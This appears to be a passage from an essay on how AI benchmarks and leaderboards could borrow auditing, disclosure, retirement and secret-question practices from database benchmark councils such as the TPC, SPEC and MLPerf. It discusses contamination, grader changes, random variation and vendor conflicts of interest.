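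AI evaluators already retire benchmarks, though without any binding rule. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because the leading models had saturated it. Developers can still quote such tests, as they did with SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI disowned it. SPEC has a stricter policy. It retired its processor benchmark CPU 2017 on 17 November 2026, after releasing a successor, and now requires anyone who publishes a new CPU 2017 result to state plainly that the benchmark has been retired. AI leaderboards could easily adopt the same rule.

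### The TPC's own AI benchmarks

The TPC already has an AI benchmark, TPCx-AI, with audits and prices. It measures how fast a system completes ten machine-learning tasks, such as transcribing speech and recognising images. On 1 May 2026 the TPC listed a Lenovo system that scored 1,272 at $168.29 per point, which implies a total price of about $214,000.

TPCx-AI is a flawed test despite its tight rules. *TPCx-AI under the Microscope* (Tolovski, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in all ten tasks. The TPC's software differs from the written specification in several places, and the TPC's rules give the software precedence. Some quality thresholds are also very low. A system can pass the speech task with a word error rate of 0.50, or one mistake for every two words. When Tolovski and colleagues corrected the faults, the benchmark's throughput rose by as much as 3.8 times, so part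 of the original score had measured wasted work in the test.

An auditor would have missed this, just as auditors approved Oracle's discrete transactions in 1992. An audit of a model's SWE-bench run would not have found the broken tasks either, so someone has to audit the benchmark itself as well as the results submitted to it.

The TPC is now designing a benchmark for generative AI. The TPC (2025) says the benchmark will report tokens per second per dollar and should resist Goodhart's law because its measures will match what particular tasks require in production. For answer quality, the TPC mentions structured tests such as MMLU, with experts scoring the more subjective qualities against a rubric.

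MMLU's questions have been public for years, which makes it an odd choice for a benchmark meant to resist Goodhart's law. This matters little if every vendor has to run the same model. Vendors often speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and MMLU can show whether this has damaged the model. If vendors may bring their own models, contamination will still be a problem, because those models may have been trained on the questions.

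### When the answer is a matter of judgement

A database query has one correct result, so an auditor can check the output against a stored copy. Szárnyas also notes that databases are mostly deterministic, whereas language models are much more random. This randomness is a separate problem from the need for judgement in grading answers, and it is easier to solve.

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 programming tasks. It always solves 100 of them, never solves 60, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 60%, but one run might give 58% and the next 62%. MLPerf's 2% convention would allow a difference of 1.2 points, or two tasks. Two runs of the same model would differ by more than that 58% of the time, even if nobody cheated. If the developer and the auditor each averaged ten runs, their averages would differ by more than the limit only about 8% of the time. An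 auditor can therefore check a system whose results vary randomly, but only with ten times as many runs or a wider tolerance.

Averaging doesn't help when people disagree about what a good answer is. An automatic grader gives a consistent score, but the score depends on the grader. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of its tests. The ranking stayed largely the same, but scores rose slightly, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. A disclosure report for an AI test should name the exact version of the grader, and an auditor should have people check a sample of its marks.

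### Memorised answers and secret training data

MLPerf's rules forbid an entrant's software from containing any information about the test data. MLCommons can enforce this, at least in principle, because the entrant did not train the model and an auditor can read the code around it. That check no longer works when developers enter their own models, because an auditor can't find leaked test questions by reading a model's billions of parameters.

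The TPC's trick of scrambling names also works less well for AI benchmarks. Scrambling the names in a database query doesn't change its difficulty, but rewording a question may make it harder. A model might also recognise a code fix it has seen before, even if the variables are renamed.

An auditor could instead search the training data for test questions. Under a non-disclosure agreement like those MLPerf uses, the auditor could keep the data confidential and publish only the amount of overlap. The search would catch exact copies but would be less effective at finding paraphrases. It also could not settle whether training on a million similar problems counts as cheating.

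Clause 0.2, the TPC's ban on benchmark specials, gives judges a list of questions to weigh, and several of them work for AI. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena would have failed on general availability, because customers could not download it. MLPerf has a similar rule for its category of available systems, which a vendor must have shipped to at least one outside customer. Judges could also ask whether a type of training helps with anything besides the test, and fresh questions from a different source would give them evidence. If a model gained 15 points on the public test and none on the fresh one, its developer would have to explain the difference.

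### Models that change after the test

Under MLPerf's rules, a result is invalid if nobody can replicate it. A tester can reinstall an old version of a database years later, but only the developer can restore an old version of a hosted model. MLPerf Endpoints treats a web address as the system under test, and a developer can change what is behind that address at any time.

An audit that takes three or four months is also too slow for AI models. MLCommons observes that major models come out every few weeks, so customers might have moved on by the time an audit finished. If leaderboards published only audited results, developers would publish their own numbers elsewhere, much as database vendors did when they ran selected TPC-DS queries instead of the full benchmark.

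MLPerf's labels are a better fit. A leaderboard could publish a new score immediately, labeled as unverified, and change the label once an auditor had repeated the test. The developer would have to keep the tested version running until the audit was done. A developer could still advertise an inflated score in the first week, when it gets the most attention, but one that often failed later checks would get a bad reputation.

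### Vendors as judges

Companies that compete on a benchmark also pay for the councils that run it. Szárnyas says that vendors join the LDBC partly to prevent new benchmarks that would put them at a disadvantage. The TPC fined members for years without telling the public. At MLCommons, the executive director and the chairs of the working group first try to reach an agreement with a company that has broken the advertising rules, and if they fail, the working group can vote.

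Industry groups sometimes act against powerful companies. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (February 2024) reported that SPEC had added a warning to well over 2,000 results because Intel's compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions, contained an optimisation that SPEC ruled unacceptable. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at more than 2,600. Buyers could have relied on these results before the ruling, as they could with Microsoft's record in 2000.

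Companies are good at catching a rival that breaks a rule, because they lose sales to it, but they have much less reason to forbid something they all do. Most of the TPC's members gave large discounts or tuned their products for its tests, and the TPC had trouble curbing both practices. A council of AI developers would probably punish a company that trained on the answers, but it might be slow to limit private variants or training on similar problems if most of its members depended on them.

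Benchmarks are also hard to keep independent. Szárnyas's employer, DuckDB Labs, maintains a small database benchmark that it took over after the original owner abandoned it. The test becomes stale if the company leaves it alone, but if the company adds features that users ask for, competitors can say it chose the ones that suit its own product. An independent tester would avoid this conflict but needs funding, and Arena gets much of its revenue from the industry it ranks.

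Buyers could pay for some of the work and vote on rules and penalties. MLCommons has invited corporate buyers to join an advisory council for MLPerf Endpoints. Giving them a share of the votes would go further, since vendors can easily ignore advice.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, which unstated requirements the hidden tests check, what the organisers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for them.

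In June, Anthropic led GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro by about 159 public tasks, and OpenAI's engineers later classed 249 public tasks as broken. In principle, the whole lead could have come from broken tasks, or the lead on the sound tasks could have been larger than the published one. OpenAI hasn't published the labels needed to check.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, which need it more. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it announced a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. A reader can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain is large, small or due to chance.

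The proposal has two weaknesses. It describes the test, whereas a TPC disclosure report describes one entrant's run. It also leaves out the harness behind each score, which a buyer needs to know.

More awkwardly, an audit trail can leak answers. If the organisers of SWE-bench announce that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`, the next model can learn the name from the announcement. Organisers can address this by repairing such tasks before publishing the details, or by removing them from the score. They could also hold back the most revealing parts until the test is retired. Labels that only mark a task as sound or broken give away much less, so organisers could publish them immediately.

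### Tests with undisclosed questions

*Surprise Benchmarking* (Benson, Binnig and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the queries secret until the test is over. Vendors would get a sample showing the general kind of work, then hand over a copy of their database. An independent organiser would run the real queries in private. A new round would take place every few months or every year, and the organiser would release the queries after each one.

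The surprises come at three levels of severity: ordinary but new queries, queries that imitate the clumsy ways people really use databases, and queries that push a system to its limits. Benson and colleagues tried all three on PostgreSQL and MonetDB, two databases that anyone can download. The researchers selected five new queries written by a language model, and two of them ran surprisingly long on PostgreSQL. MonetDB failed on a filter with 10,000 conditions, which PostgreSQL finished in a fraction of a second. PostgreSQL failed on an arithmetic expression with a million parts, which took MonetDB two minutes.

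These results show that the familiar TPC-H queries had missed some weaknesses. They are poor evidence that vendors had tuned for TPC-H because, as Benson and colleagues acknowledge, the new queries may have been harder. Likewise, when AI models score lower on newly written questions, the new questions may be harder than the old ones.

For AI, the plan works best with open-weight models, which an organiser can run on its own machines. Questions put to a hosted model go to its developer's servers, so the developer could keep them and train on them. Benson and colleagues suggest testing cloud databases through ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify, and an AI tester could do the same. This stops the provider from preparing for the test, but it doesn't make the questions safe to reuse. The provider's contract may also forbid publishing the results.

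Artificial Analysis has moved some way in this direction. Version 4.2 of its index added AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, and gave more weight to hidden questions to prevent gaming. But secrecy also hides the tester's mistakes, so a private test with 30% broken tasks would look as authoritative as a sound one. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them, whereas nobody outside Artificial Analysis can search AA-Briefcase for similar faults.

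A tester could get most of both benefits by letting a few outside reviewers examine the questions under a non-disclosure agreement before each round. After the round, the tester would publish the questions, the marking rules and every model's answers. Anyone could then find errors and recalculate the scores, though these corrections would come late. Reviewers who work for AI developers should not see the questions early, which excludes many of the people best able to judge them.

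Benson and colleagues also consider letting vendors take part privately, to attract those whose products have known weaknesses. That would recreate the problem of private variants on Chatbot Arena. An organiser that allowed it should at least disclose how many private entries each vendor made.

New questions in every round make it hard to measure progress between rounds. If the best score falls from 80% to 74%, the models may have got worse or the questions may have got harder. To check, the organiser could run the same few open-weight models each time, since nobody else can alter its saved copies. If those models also lose about six points, the new questions are probably about six points harder. The comparison is only approximate, because a newer model may do better on unfamiliar kinds of question than an older one.

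The work of creating new tests may limit how far AI benchmarks can adopt the TPC's rules. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but people know how to do it, while they have a much less clear idea of how to create meaningful tests for the best models. Under a rotating scheme, someone would have to create such tests for every round.
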